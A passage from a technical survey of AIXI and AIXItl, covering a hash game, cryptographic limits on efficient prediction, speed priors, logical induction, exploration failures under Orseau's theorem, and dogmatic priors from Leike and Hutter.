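Steps 1 and 2 happen only once and take on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) computation steps, while each later action takes on the order of 2^l · t. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10³⁶ computation steps per action, or 40 billion years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. The setup takes even longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Limiting proofs to l_P = 1,000 bits would still require checking about 10³⁰¹ strings.

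Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program that stays within the limits l and t and has a validity proof of at most l_P bits. After every history, AIXItl's reward estimate w is at least as high as that of any such program. The theorem doesn't compare the rewards the agents actually earn. AIXItl may choose a worse program over one that acts well but can't justify a high w, and it never considers a valid program without a short enough proof. It may also switch programs at every step, and Hutter notes that a program can do badly when it has to continue another's strategy, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

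Proofs can sometimes replace long computations. For example, if a short but slow program and a longer but fast one provably print the same digits of π, AIXItl can take the short program's weight into account without running it. In the hash game, AIXItl would need to prove that the current h has a matching s without finding s.

### The argument that AIXItl cannot learn

According to *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, AIXItl may press the wrong button however long it plays. The argument has six steps:

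1. AIXItl acts on proved lower bounds on the expected reward under ξ.
2. When it has to press a button, it has seen h but not s, so it cannot prove that h is a hash.
3. It therefore cannot use the explanations in which every h, including the current one, is a hash.
4. It has to fall back on explanations in which h was a hash in every earlier round but is an arbitrary string now. These explanations single out the current round.
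5. An explanation that already singles out the current round can also reverse the reward in that round. This probably makes it longer, but in some programming languages it might be shorter.
6. The earlier rounds provide no evidence against such a reversal, however many there have been.

The post concludes that AIXItl may keep pressing 0. It attributes this to poor handling of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but one hasn't been able to work out. A reasonable player would assume that the new h is a hash, like all the others.

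A commenter objected that the link between h and s has nothing to do with the link between the button and the reward, and that if AIXItl failed here, it would also fail when h and s were random noise. The author replied that if there were a test for valid hashes and the current h failed it, the player would know that the game had changed and might have good reason to change strategy. The author thought AIXItl treats the lack of a proof the same way as a failed test.

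### Which steps hold

The first step matches Hutter's definition. The second holds if SHA-512 is as strong as it seems. Suppose a valid program gave a much higher w whenever h was a hash. It could not do the same for random strings, because its w would then exceed its true expected reward. The program would therefore be a fast test for telling hashes from random strings. No published attack on SHA-512 provides such a test, though nobody has proved that none exists.

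Hutter points out that AIXItl could factor an RSA key once, given enough setup time, and decrypt messages easily afterwards. This would not help in the hash game, because each round uses a new h.

The third and fourth steps depend on the lengths of the explanations. Suppose again that a program containing SHA-512 is 10,000 bits longer than one that copies the strings from its input. After 100 complete rounds and a new h, the lengths are roughly as follows, leaving out the parts that all three share:

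| Explanation | Length in bits | Can AIXItl use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every h is a hash | 35,856 | No |
| Every h was a hash until now, and this one is arbitrary | 36,124 | Yes |
| All the strings are arbitrary | 77,312 | Yes |

The best explanation that AIXItl can use does single out the current round. This also distinguishes the hashes from noise, to which the commenter compared them. If the strings were random, the explanation in the last row would be the best one. It treats all rounds alike, so reversing the reward in the current round n would take about K(n) extra bits to specify n. With hashes, the explanation in the middle row already includes those bits.

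The argument is weaker at the fifth step. Suppose that reversing the reward takes 10 extra bits and only the next reward counts. AIXItl's lower bound for pressing 1 is then about 1,024 times its lower bound for pressing 0, whether it has played 30 rounds or 30 million, so it presses 1 every time. What it learned in earlier rounds carries over because reusing the old reward rule takes fewer bits than adding a new one.

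On a universal machine where the reversal makes the program 10 bits shorter, AIXItl presses 0 instead. It receives nothing, sees s, and can confirm that the round was ordinary. It then faces the same problem with the next h.

The post therefore makes a good case that more rounds don't strengthen AIXItl's preference for the right button, though they should. This claim is weaker than the post's title suggests, since on many machines AIXItl would still press 1. The post contains no formal proof, and a complete one would have to show which programs have validity proofs of at most l_P bits.

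The commenter's objection would be right for an agent that took the strings as given and predicted only the rewards, just as Bauwens and Kuznetsov's online semimeasures predict only the labels. Such an agent would never have to explain h, but AIXItl does, because ξ assigns probabilities to observations as well as rewards. In many other environments, AIXItl needs to predict observations to plan.

### Simple sequences that defeat every efficient predictor

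AIXItl's trouble comes partly from its reliance on proofs, but cryptography suggests a limit that applies to every practical predictor. Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input, and they allow it to make random choices.

A one-way function can be computed efficiently but is hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips, meaning that any such test outputs "yes" almost equally often for both kinds of string. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that one-way functions can be turned into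 pseudorandom generators and vice versa.

These definitions concern inputs of growing length, so they don't strictly apply to a single fixed function such as SHA-512. In the hash game, though, SHA-512 acts as a generator that stretches 256 random bits into 512.

Suppose an efficient predictor could guess the next bit of a pseudorandom generator's output correctly 51% of the time. We could then run it on a string of 100,000 bits and count its correct guesses. The share of correct guesses would be about 51% on the generator's output, but almost always between 49.5% and 50.5% on coin flips. This count would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

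If pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient predictor does noticeably better than chance on their output, averaged over seeds. But each output has a short program that generates it, so M would learn to predict it, as it does the keyed stream.

Putnam's adversary has to simulate the predictor it defeats, so it needs more time than the predictor does. A pseudorandom generator is stronger in this respect, because it runs in a fixed polynomial time and defeats even predictors whose running time is a much larger polynomial.

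The same assumption, that secure cryptography exists, also rules out efficient learning in a more general setting. Suppose one efficient process picks examples and another picks a small logic circuit that labels them. Goldberg and colleagues show that no efficient learner can then predict the labels even slightly better than chance for every such pair. They add that this doesn't conflict with the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that practical systems can learn arbitrary circuits.

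Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) calls whether they exist the most important open problem in cryptography. There are many candidates, such as multiplying two large primes, but they are believed to be secure only because attempts to break them have failed.

### Prediction without one-way functions

If one-way functions did not exist, efficient prediction would be possible for a very wide range of sources. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved this in 1990, using a task called universal extrapolation. In this task, an algorithm receives a fast program that turns random bits into a string, and the beginning of one of that program's outputs. It must then produce a random continuation with approximately the right probabilities. As Liu and Pass report, one-way functions exist exactly when no efficient algorithm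 can do this for all such programs.

Inverting a function makes extrapolation possible because one can find random bits that could have produced the data so far, then run the program on them a little longer to predict what comes next. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the 1990 theorem as the claim that, without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can take a program's output and return random bits with nearly the same distribution as those that could have produced it. The formal version guarantees this for infinitely many input lengths, but not necessarily all.

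If the program is a universal machine with a time limit, the recovered bits contain a program for the data, and shorter programs come up more often. This efficiently approximates Solomonoff's method. But a source with an s-bit program produces only about a 2^(−s) share of the machine's outputs, so an inversion algorithm that rarely fails overall could still fail on everything from that source. For some sources, the running time of the older methods therefore grows exponentially with s.

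Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima continued this work in 2023. In 2026 they removed the exponential running time under a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Their predictor divides the data into blocks. It gives the universal machine all earlier blocks as background information and has the machine continue only the current block, which keeps the running time polynomial.

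Goldberg and colleagues sketch a simplified version of the theorem, in which the predictor needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations to come within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of the steps. For s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 100,000 observations, ignoring constants. Solomonoff's method, with unlimited computation, needs about as many. The corresponding figure in the full theorem, which also covers very small δ, is about 10¹³. They list closing this gap as an open problem.

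Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded complexity, Kᵗ, is "mildly hard on average" for a suitable polynomial time limit t. "Mildly hard" means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings.

Approximate answers are easy by comparison, because most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The hard part is recognizing the rare strings that have short, fast programs, such as the outputs of a pseudorandom generator. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) lists several later results of this kind, including one by Hirahara that was the first to use worst-case instead of average-case hardness.

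An efficient general method of prediction would break most of modern cryptography. If we trust this cryptography, we should expect agents with limited computation to encounter simple data they cannot decode.

### Giving slow explanations less weight

One response is to change the prior so that it penalizes running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a "speed prior" in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant:

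S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), over all programs p that print x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that it uses 2^(−2ℓ(p)), so each extra bit of length divides the weight by four. Under either prior, programs that are much slower than the fastest explanation eventually contribute almost nothing.

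Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt predicts well whenever a polynomial-time program can estimate the source's probabilities up to a constant factor. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities has an expected total loss of L over n steps, the extra loss from using S_Kt is at most

2D + 2√(L · D)

where D grows no faster than a constant times log n. When a polynomial-time program prints the whole sequence, both priors therefore make at most a logarithmic number of errors. Filan and colleagues suspect that their general result for noisy sources does not hold for Schmidhuber's prior.

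For the keyed stream, the penalty for running time is small. If the generator takes a billion steps to print a million bits, the penalty is 30 bits, which raises the limit on the summed error from 1,564 under M to about 1,584 under S_Kt. This is consistent with the result that no efficient predictor can learn such a stream, because computing S_Kt is not efficient. Filan and colleagues' algorithm takes doubly exponential time in general, and exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior. They also used an adversarial sequence to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely on all strings.

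If a polynomial-time program p prints a sequence, Schmidhuber's speed prior can be computed along that sequence in polynomial time. However, the number of steps includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The keyed stream's program is 2,256 bits long, so this factor is 2⁴⁵¹². A speed prior penalizes programs for the time they take to run, but the difficulty here is finding the program.

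In the hash game, a program that contains SHA-512 and the correct strings s runs quickly, so it keeps nearly all of its weight under S_Kt. An agent that used exact values of S_Kt in place of ξ would therefore infer s from h after about 20 rounds, as AIXI does. It would probably also press 1 in most rounds, but this is a conjecture, because Filan and colleagues proved results only about prediction. An agent with a realistic time limit could not compute these values, so its play would depend on how it approximated them.

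Vovk proposed a different approach in 1989, which fixes limits on time and code length in advance. For a chosen polynomial time limit, Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time and learns any source whose probabilities a program can compute within that limit while reading only about log n bits of its code, where n is the number of observations. If the code limit is exactly log₂ n bits, a million observations allow about 20 bits, far too few to hold a 256-bit key.

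### Putting a price on unproved facts

Logical induction addresses the post's complaint more directly, because it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The method is also called Garrabrant induction, after Scott Garrabrant.

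*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the algorithm as a prediction market. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Proofs limit what a set of shares can be worth. For example, once someone proves that P and Q are not both true, a share in P and a share in Q are together worth at most a dollar.

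The prices must satisfy the logical induction criterion, which requires, roughly, that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. As a result, the prices come to reflect any pattern of truth and falsehood that a polynomial-time program can generate, often long before the algorithm could check the statements themselves. When the truth values look random, the prices come to match suitable statistics, such as how often similar statements have been true.

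In each round of the hash game, the relevant statement is "the current h is the hash of some 256-bit string". Suppose its price stayed at 90 cents. A trader could buy one share each round and wait for s, then prove the statement by computing SHA-512 once. The trader would never risk more than 90 cents at a time and would make $1,000 in 10,000 rounds, with no limit on later profits. The criterion forbids this, so the price would have to approach a dollar. The price of "the first bit of s is 1" would probably stay near 50 cents, because no efficient trader could predict the bit from h.

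These prices match what the post describes as reasonable, but applying the theory to the game is partly conjecture. The patterns in *Logical Induction* come from programs, whereas the environment generates each h from fresh random bits. The criterion also covers only probabilities, so an agent would still need a rule for turning them into actions.

Under one possible rule, the agent would multiply each explanation's weight by the probability that the explanation fits the current h. In the example after 100 rounds, the explanation in which every h is a hash is 268 bits shorter than the best one AIXItl can use. Even if the agent assigned only a one-in-a-million probability to the current h being a hash, the shorter explanation would still have about 2²⁴⁸ times as much weight as the other. An explanation that reverses the reward in the current round would again need extra bits to specify that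 round, so past rounds would count as evidence about which button gives the reward.

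## Does AIXI explore enough to find a hidden reward?

An agent with unlimited computation can decode everything it observes, but it still has to try an action to find out what that action would do, and it may lose reward by trying. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain on balance. In some computable environments, it therefore stops exploring and never obtains a better reward.

### What a test is worth

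In the hash game, the value of trying the other button depended on how many rounds were left. With geometric discounting, it depends on the discount factor γ instead. Suppose a safe action pays 1/2 at every step, and the agent believes that an untried alternative will pay 1 every time with probability q and otherwise nothing. If the agent tries the alternative once and then stays with the better action, the value is

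q · 1 + (1 − q) · γ · 1/2

The safe action alone has a value of 1/2, so the test is worthwhile when

q / (1 − q) > 1 − γ

The left side is the odds that the test succeeds. With γ = 0.9, the odds must be better than 1 to 10, so q must be above 1/11, or about 9%. With γ = 0.99, a q of 1% is enough. The agent loses one safe reward if the test fails, whatever the value of γ, but a more patient agent gains more if it succeeds.

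The agent needs better odds to try a longer test. If the alternative gives no reward until the agent has entered a 20-press code, q must be above γ^(−20) − 1, which is 22% for γ = 0.99. For the agent to try such a code with a one-in-a-million chance of working, 1 − γ would have to be below about 5 · 10⁻⁸, which means that rewards 20 million steps away still matter. If the safe action gave no reward and entering codes carried no risk, even a tiny chance would be enough, because the agent would lose nothing by trying.

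Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI values only exploration that it expects to be useful, unlike agents that receive a bonus for novelty. A screen of random noise shows a new picture at every step, so a novelty bonus could keep an agent watching it indefinitely. AIXI gains nothing from watching unless the pictures help it earn reward.

### Hutter's conjecture and Orseau's theorem

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible in every environment of a class. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of this property. The strong form requires the agent's value to approach the best attainable value. The weak form requires only that the average shortfall over time tends to 0, so the agent may make serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

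Both forms measure how far the agent falls short of the best policy from its current history onward. An agent that is already in a trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

Lattimore and Hutter report that Hutter's 2005 book conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Meulemans and colleagues describe the conjecture as one of strong asymptotic optimality. Laurent Orseau refuted both versions with a theorem he first proved in 2010 and published in a journal in 2013 as *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. Lattimore and Hutter find the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way.

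Leike gives a short proof with two environments, μ and ν, in which the agent can either stay or go:

| Environment | Stay | Go |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 1/2 | A long detour without reward, then back to the start |
| ν | 1/2 | The same as in μ until step t₀, then 1 at every step |

In μ, a detour that begins at step t lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discounted future reward is left. With γ = 0.99, a detour lasts 688 steps if it begins at step 1,000 and 1,375 steps if it begins at step 1,000,000. When the agent takes the detour, its value in μ is therefore at most 1/t.

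Suppose AIXI kept taking detours in μ forever. On-policy convergence implies that its estimate of its own future reward becomes accurate. The true value at the start of each detour is at most 1/t, so the estimates at those times would have to approach 0.

μ is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Staying forever is worth 1/2 in μ, so AIXI's estimate for staying is at least w(μ)/2. AIXI chooses the action with the highest estimate, so whenever it goes, its estimate for going is also at least w(μ)/2. This contradicts the previous step, so AIXI takes only finitely many detours.

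If w(μ) is 2^(−20), for example, the estimate cannot fall below 2^(−21), but the true value of a detour is below that level after about 2.1 million steps. The theorem gives no time for the last detour, because on-policy convergence has no guaranteed rate.

Let t₀ be a step after the last detour has ended, and place AIXI in ν. Up to t₀, it sees the same things as in μ. Its policy depends only on its history, so it keeps staying, and its history matches the one in μ forever. From t₀ on, AIXI earns 1/2 at every step, while going would earn 1, so the average shortfall doesn't vanish either.

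ν is computable even though AIXI is not. A program for ν needs only the number t₀ and doesn't have to simulate the agent. This makes the argument more powerful than Putnam's, in which the adversary has to run the predictor it defeats.

The proof applies to every Bayes-optimal agent that gives positive weight to all computable environments, as long as its discount factors are computable. Changing the weights can change where the failure occurs but cannot prevent it. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent settles for a strategy once it no longer expects further tests to bring a net gain in reward.

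### An agent that stops after three tests

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a smaller example with exact weights. A safe action always pays 1/2. The other action pays 0 before step i and 1 from step i on. The agent doesn't know i, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinite, in which case the better reward never appears. Its prior weights are

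w(∞) = 1/2 and w(i) = 1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2))

The finite values of i share a total weight of 1/2, and half of this belongs to i = 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the other action once at step 0 has a value of

1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 0.9 · 1/2 = 0.5875

This is more than the 0.5 from never testing, so the agent will explore.

Suppose it tests at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every i up to 100 and leaves "never" with a share of 102/103. Even if the reward appeared in time for the next test in all the remaining cases, that test would be worth at most

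102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455

The agent therefore never tests again.

Cohen and colleagues compare individual plans without working out the best one, but we can find it by reasoning backwards. After a failure at step s, the chance that a test at a later step n succeeds is

(n − s) / ((n + 2)(s + 3))

This is always below 1/(s + 3), and a test needs a chance above 1/11. A failure at step 8 or later is therefore final. Comparing the possible plans before that point gives the following schedule, which ends as soon as a test succeeds:

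| Step of the test | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 7 | 17% |
| 106 | 9.2% |

The agent skips step 0 because waiting one step raises the chance from 1/4 to 1/3, and that increase is worth the delay. After a failure at step 7, the chance doesn't exceed 1/11 until step 98, so the agent waits a long time before the last test.

If the test at step 106 fails, the agent still assigns a probability of 1/109 to a reward appearing later. This probability never changes, because the safe action gives a reward of 1/2 in every case. If the reward appears at step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on.

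### Rewards hidden at simple times

AIXI's prior gives more weight to steps with short descriptions, as M does when it predicts changes in a sequence. We can adapt the example by giving each finite i a weight of 2^(−K(i)), up to a constant factor, and keeping the weight of "never" at 1/2.

This variation is an illustration derived from the example, not a published theorem. Its figures are rough because they use Hutter's upper bound on K(n) without the constant, as in the hash game. A program can describe 2²⁰ by describing 20, which takes about 8.5 bits, while a typical number of similar size, such as 1,361,207, takes about 29.

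| Step at which the reward appears | Weight in the original example | Weight from program length |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 5 · 10⁻¹³ | 3 · 10⁻³ |
| 1,361,207 | 3 · 10⁻¹³ | 2 · 10⁻⁹ |

The original weights are nearly equal. With weights based on program length, the reward at step 2²⁰ has more than a million times the weight of the other reward, and more weight than the million or so steps between 2²⁰ and 2²¹ combined.

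The agent therefore has to be more patient to test at less simple times. If the reward could appear only at step 2²⁰ or never, testing at that step would be worthwhile once 1 − γ was below about 0.5%. For step 1,361,207, 1 − γ would have to be below about 4 in a billion. This makes AIXI much more likely to find a reward that appears at a simple time than at an arbitrary one.

Weights from program length also keep the agent trying for longer. After a failure at step 1,000,000, the original weights leave only 0.00005% for all later steps, while the formula's weights, scaled to the same total of 1/2, leave about 1.7%. With γ = 0.9, the agent then stops trying for good after a failure somewhere after step 100, instead of at step 8. It still stops eventually, because any weights with a finite sum leave less and less for later steps.

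### Where a Bayesian agent does become optimal

The favorable result predates Orseau's theorem. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter studies Markov decision processes, where the next percept, called a state, depends only on the latest state and action. Such a process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which means that every state stays reachable and no mistake is permanent.

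Hutter proves that a Bayesian agent's value approaches the best attainable value with probability 1 if the agent considers only ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and its effective horizon grows without limit. The proof uses the more general result that the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the optimum in every environment of a class, on every history, if some sequence of policies does.

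To see why, call the gap between a policy's value and the best attainable value its shortfall. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value under the current weights, so it also has the smallest average shortfall. For the true environment μ and any other policy, this gives

w(μ | h) · (Bayes-optimal shortfall in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · (other policy's shortfall in ν)

If the right side tends to 0, so does the left. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment μ does not tend to 0, so the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall in μ must tend to 0.

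The remaining step is to find policies that make the right side go to zero. Hutter uses one that ignores the past, acts at random for a while, estimates how each action changes the state, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. The estimation error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of random steps. The random phase must therefore keep getting longer, while the reward lost to it must become negligible.

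Only a growing horizon allows both. With discount factors of 1/k², 100 random steps at step 10,000 use up about 1% of the remaining discount weight, and 1,000 random steps at step 1,000,000 use up only 0.1%. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, 100 random steps use up 63% whenever they occur. Hutter's condition that the ratio of successive discount factors tends to 1 holds for 1/k² but not for geometric discounting.

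Hutter also proves a version for agents that count all rewards equally over a fixed lifespan of m steps. For these agents, about m^(2/3) random steps are enough to bring the average reward to within order m^(−1/3) of the optimum. With a lifespan of a million steps, that means 10,000 random steps and a shortfall of about 1%, ignoring constants.

Orseau's construction is impossible in this setting. It requires detours that grow longer with time, but a random policy moves between two states of a finite process in a fixed number of steps on average. It also requires the rules of ν to change at t₀, and the rules of a Markov decision process never change.

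The theorem doesn't cover AIXI, even when AIXI faces an ergodic process, because AIXI also considers every other computable environment. Leike and Hutter point out that no policy satisfies the theorem's condition in such a large class. With a bounded horizon, even an agent that considers only ergodic processes can fail, because a misleading prior can keep it from exploring.

Leike notes that the theorem has caused great confusion because its original wording didn't make clear how the history arises. The actions in the history may come from another policy, and if that policy explores enough, a Bayesian agent can learn from the history how to act optimally. AIXI's weakness is therefore that it may not explore enough to collect this evidence itself.

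### Is it right to stop?

Genewein and colleagues present the end of exploration as part of AIXI's solution, writing that once AIXI has "sufficient certainty about the environment, it naturally stops exploring". No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior.

The example with three tests supports this defense. Before the first step, the agent assigns a probability of only 1/216 to a reward that appears after its last test. A fourth test at step 1,000 would have a 0.8% chance of success. The possible success would add about 0.004 to the agent's expected value, while the possible failure would subtract about 0.05.

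Hutter proves a general version of this trade-off. If another policy does better than the Bayes-optimal one in some environments, it must do worse in others, and its losses, weighted by the prior, are at least as large as its gains. So if an agent gains reward by exploring more than AIXI in some environments, it must lose at least as much in others, weighted by AIXI's prior.

Cohen and colleagues, whose paper is about the dangers of exploration, also think that stopping exploration "seems like reasonable behavior". In an online discussion of the paper, Dai asked why they had called for more theory about "parenting" artificial agents instead of simply recommending Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality. The reply was that the simplest form of parenting already involves a parent helping a Bayes-optimal agent.

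In defending AIXI, Genewein and colleagues concede that it "does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment". Their phrase "sufficient certainty" can mislead, because AIXI can stop exploring while it is still quite uncertain. With γ = 0.5, for example, a test is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/3, so the agent would decline one with a 30% chance of doubling its reward forever. Whether it stops depends on what it knows, how much reward it would give up by testing, and how far ahead it plans.

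Asymptotic optimality may also be too strict a requirement, since Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent with a computable discount function can achieve the strong form. They expect that AIXI with an added exploration component would achieve the weak form for some kinds of discounting.

Whether the agent is right to stop exploring depends on its prior. If hidden rewards are common in the real world but rare under that prior, the agent will stop too early, and nothing it experiences afterwards will reveal the mistake.

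## How much does the choice of simplicity prior matter?

Changing the universal machine changes the simplicity prior. A predictor makes at most a constant number of extra errors as a result, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. With some universal machines, AIXI never tries a better action.

Müller gives an extreme example of how much priors can differ in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. A string of a million coin flips has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. A modified machine prints this string whenever its input starts with 0. If the input starts with 1, it runs the rest as an ordinary program. On the modified machine, the string has a probability above 1/2.

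Using the altered machine hardly harms a predictor. Every ordinary program is one bit longer on it, so the predictor makes at most k + 1 wrong guesses, instead of k, on a sequence with a k-bit program. If the special string doesn't match the data, the data soon rule it out.

The constant can matter more for predictors that people can build, since these only approximate the ideal mixture. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, and the predictor's expected logarithmic loss is η bits above the ideal, their bound on the added error is of order c + 4^c · η. With c = 10, the factor 4^c is about a million.

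### A prior that punishes disobedience

The prior that keeps AIXI alternating between the two buttons in the hash game is an example of Leike and Hutter's main construction. Choose a computable policy π, a universal mixture ξ and a small number ε, such as 0.01. Then define an environment ν as follows:

- While the agent follows π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does.
- After the agent's first departure from π, ν pays 0 forever.

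A program can compute π and approximate ξ from below, so it can also approximate ν from below. This means that ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments. Now mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

The new mixture still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is universal too.

As long as the agent obeys π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their shares, which are

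1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ

With ε = 0.01, the share of ν stays at 1/1.01, or about 99%, however long the agent lives.

Following π has the same value under ν and ξ, so obedience is worth at least V(π, ξ | h). A departure is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Its value under the new mixture is therefore at most

0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099

If V(π, ξ | h), the value the agent expects from following the policy π, is above 0.01, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent therefore considers deviating from π only when it expects almost nothing from following it. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because the threat of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary policy.

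For example, suppose one arm of a slot machine always pays 1/2 and the other always pays 1. Let π be the policy of always pulling the first arm. AIXI with this dogmatic prior correctly learns that the first arm pays 1/2, but never pulls the second. One pull of the second arm would refute ν, because ν predicts a reward of 0 and the agent would receive 1.

Orseau proved that every prior fails in some environment. Here, the environment can be as simple as a bandit with two fixed arms, and from the first step a bad prior keeps the agent from exploring.

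Every universal prior includes environments like ν, and a dogmatic prior just gives one of them far more weight. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) treats the possibility of such environments as useful for safety. An agent that considers every possible environment has a reason to be cautious, because it can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the lowest reward forever.

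### One correct guess in three

AIXI's actions can diverge far from its predictions, even when it is rewarded for predicting correctly. Suppose the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence of ones and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy π that repeats the guesses 1, 0, 0 gets an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would get 1/2. Under a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI soon becomes almost certain that the next bit is a 1, but it still guesses 0 two times out of three because it expects any departure from π to end all future reward.

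An agent that knew the reward rule in advance would not make this mistake. AIXI has to learn the rule, and the dogmatic prior makes it believe that the rule holds only while it follows a prescribed policy.

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it considers only the next reward (a horizon of 1), because future punishment then doesn't count. When π prescribes a 0, the agent is nearly certain to receive nothing for obeying. The expected reward for guessing 1 is small under the dogmatic prior, but it eventually exceeds the expected reward for guessing 0. The agent then guesses 1 and receives a reward, which refutes ν.

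This reasoning holds only if the agent can predict the bits almost with certainty. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, and that π always guesses 0. Obeying π is then worth about 0.4 at every step, far more than the 0.0099 that departing from it could be worth. The agent would keep making the worse guess even with a horizon of 1.

### A prior under which every action is equally good

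If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, another machine can make AIXI indifferent between all policies. For example, with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the altered machine first reads 1,000 bits of its program. It then runs the rest of the program on the original machine, swapping the two buttons at step t whenever the t-th of those bits is a 1.

For every program in which button 1 gives the reward at some step, there is now an equally long program in which button 0 gives it instead. Each step has its own swap bit, so seeing which button gave the reward at step 1 doesn't help the agent predict which one will at step 2. All policies have the same expected reward under this "indifference prior", so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

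The machine has no program of 1,000 bits or fewer, and it would also mislead a predictor. The usual bound on wrong guesses is the length of the shortest program, which here exceeds the number of steps in the agent's life. The machine also has to be matched to the agent's lifetime, so the proof would not apply if the agent lived for 10,000 steps.

Leike and Hutter show that for any policy, even an uncomputable one, some dogmatic universal prior makes it the only optimal policy for an agent with a fixed lifetime. This works because a finite table can store every action the policy would take in that lifetime.

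### What remains of AIXI's optimality

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score for a policy π is its average value over all environments, weighted by simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by definition, but only if the agent and the measure use the same machine. Genewein and colleagues still describe AIXI as the upper bound, which holds only under this condition.

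For a fixed measure, a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score by storing the worst actions for an initial period long enough that discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI follows it through this period and scores almost as badly.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Let a be AIXI's first action, and give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the reward is always 0 after a and always 1 after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, we can choose a universal prior that brings its score as close to the maximum as we like.

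Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this doesn't set AIXI apart from other policies, whichever prior it uses.

Their proof starts with a policy σ that does better than π in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h that both could produce. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts in h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than σ in this environment, so σ doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment.

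The environment only needs to store h and one action, so it is computable even if π is not. It also has finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is just as uninformative for much smaller classes of environments. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

Hutter predicted in his 2005 book that AIXI would prove universally optimal. Leike replied that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". AIXI is still optimal under its own prior, but nearly any policy is close to optimal under some universal prior, so this no longer distinguishes AIXI.

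### Could we require short translators?

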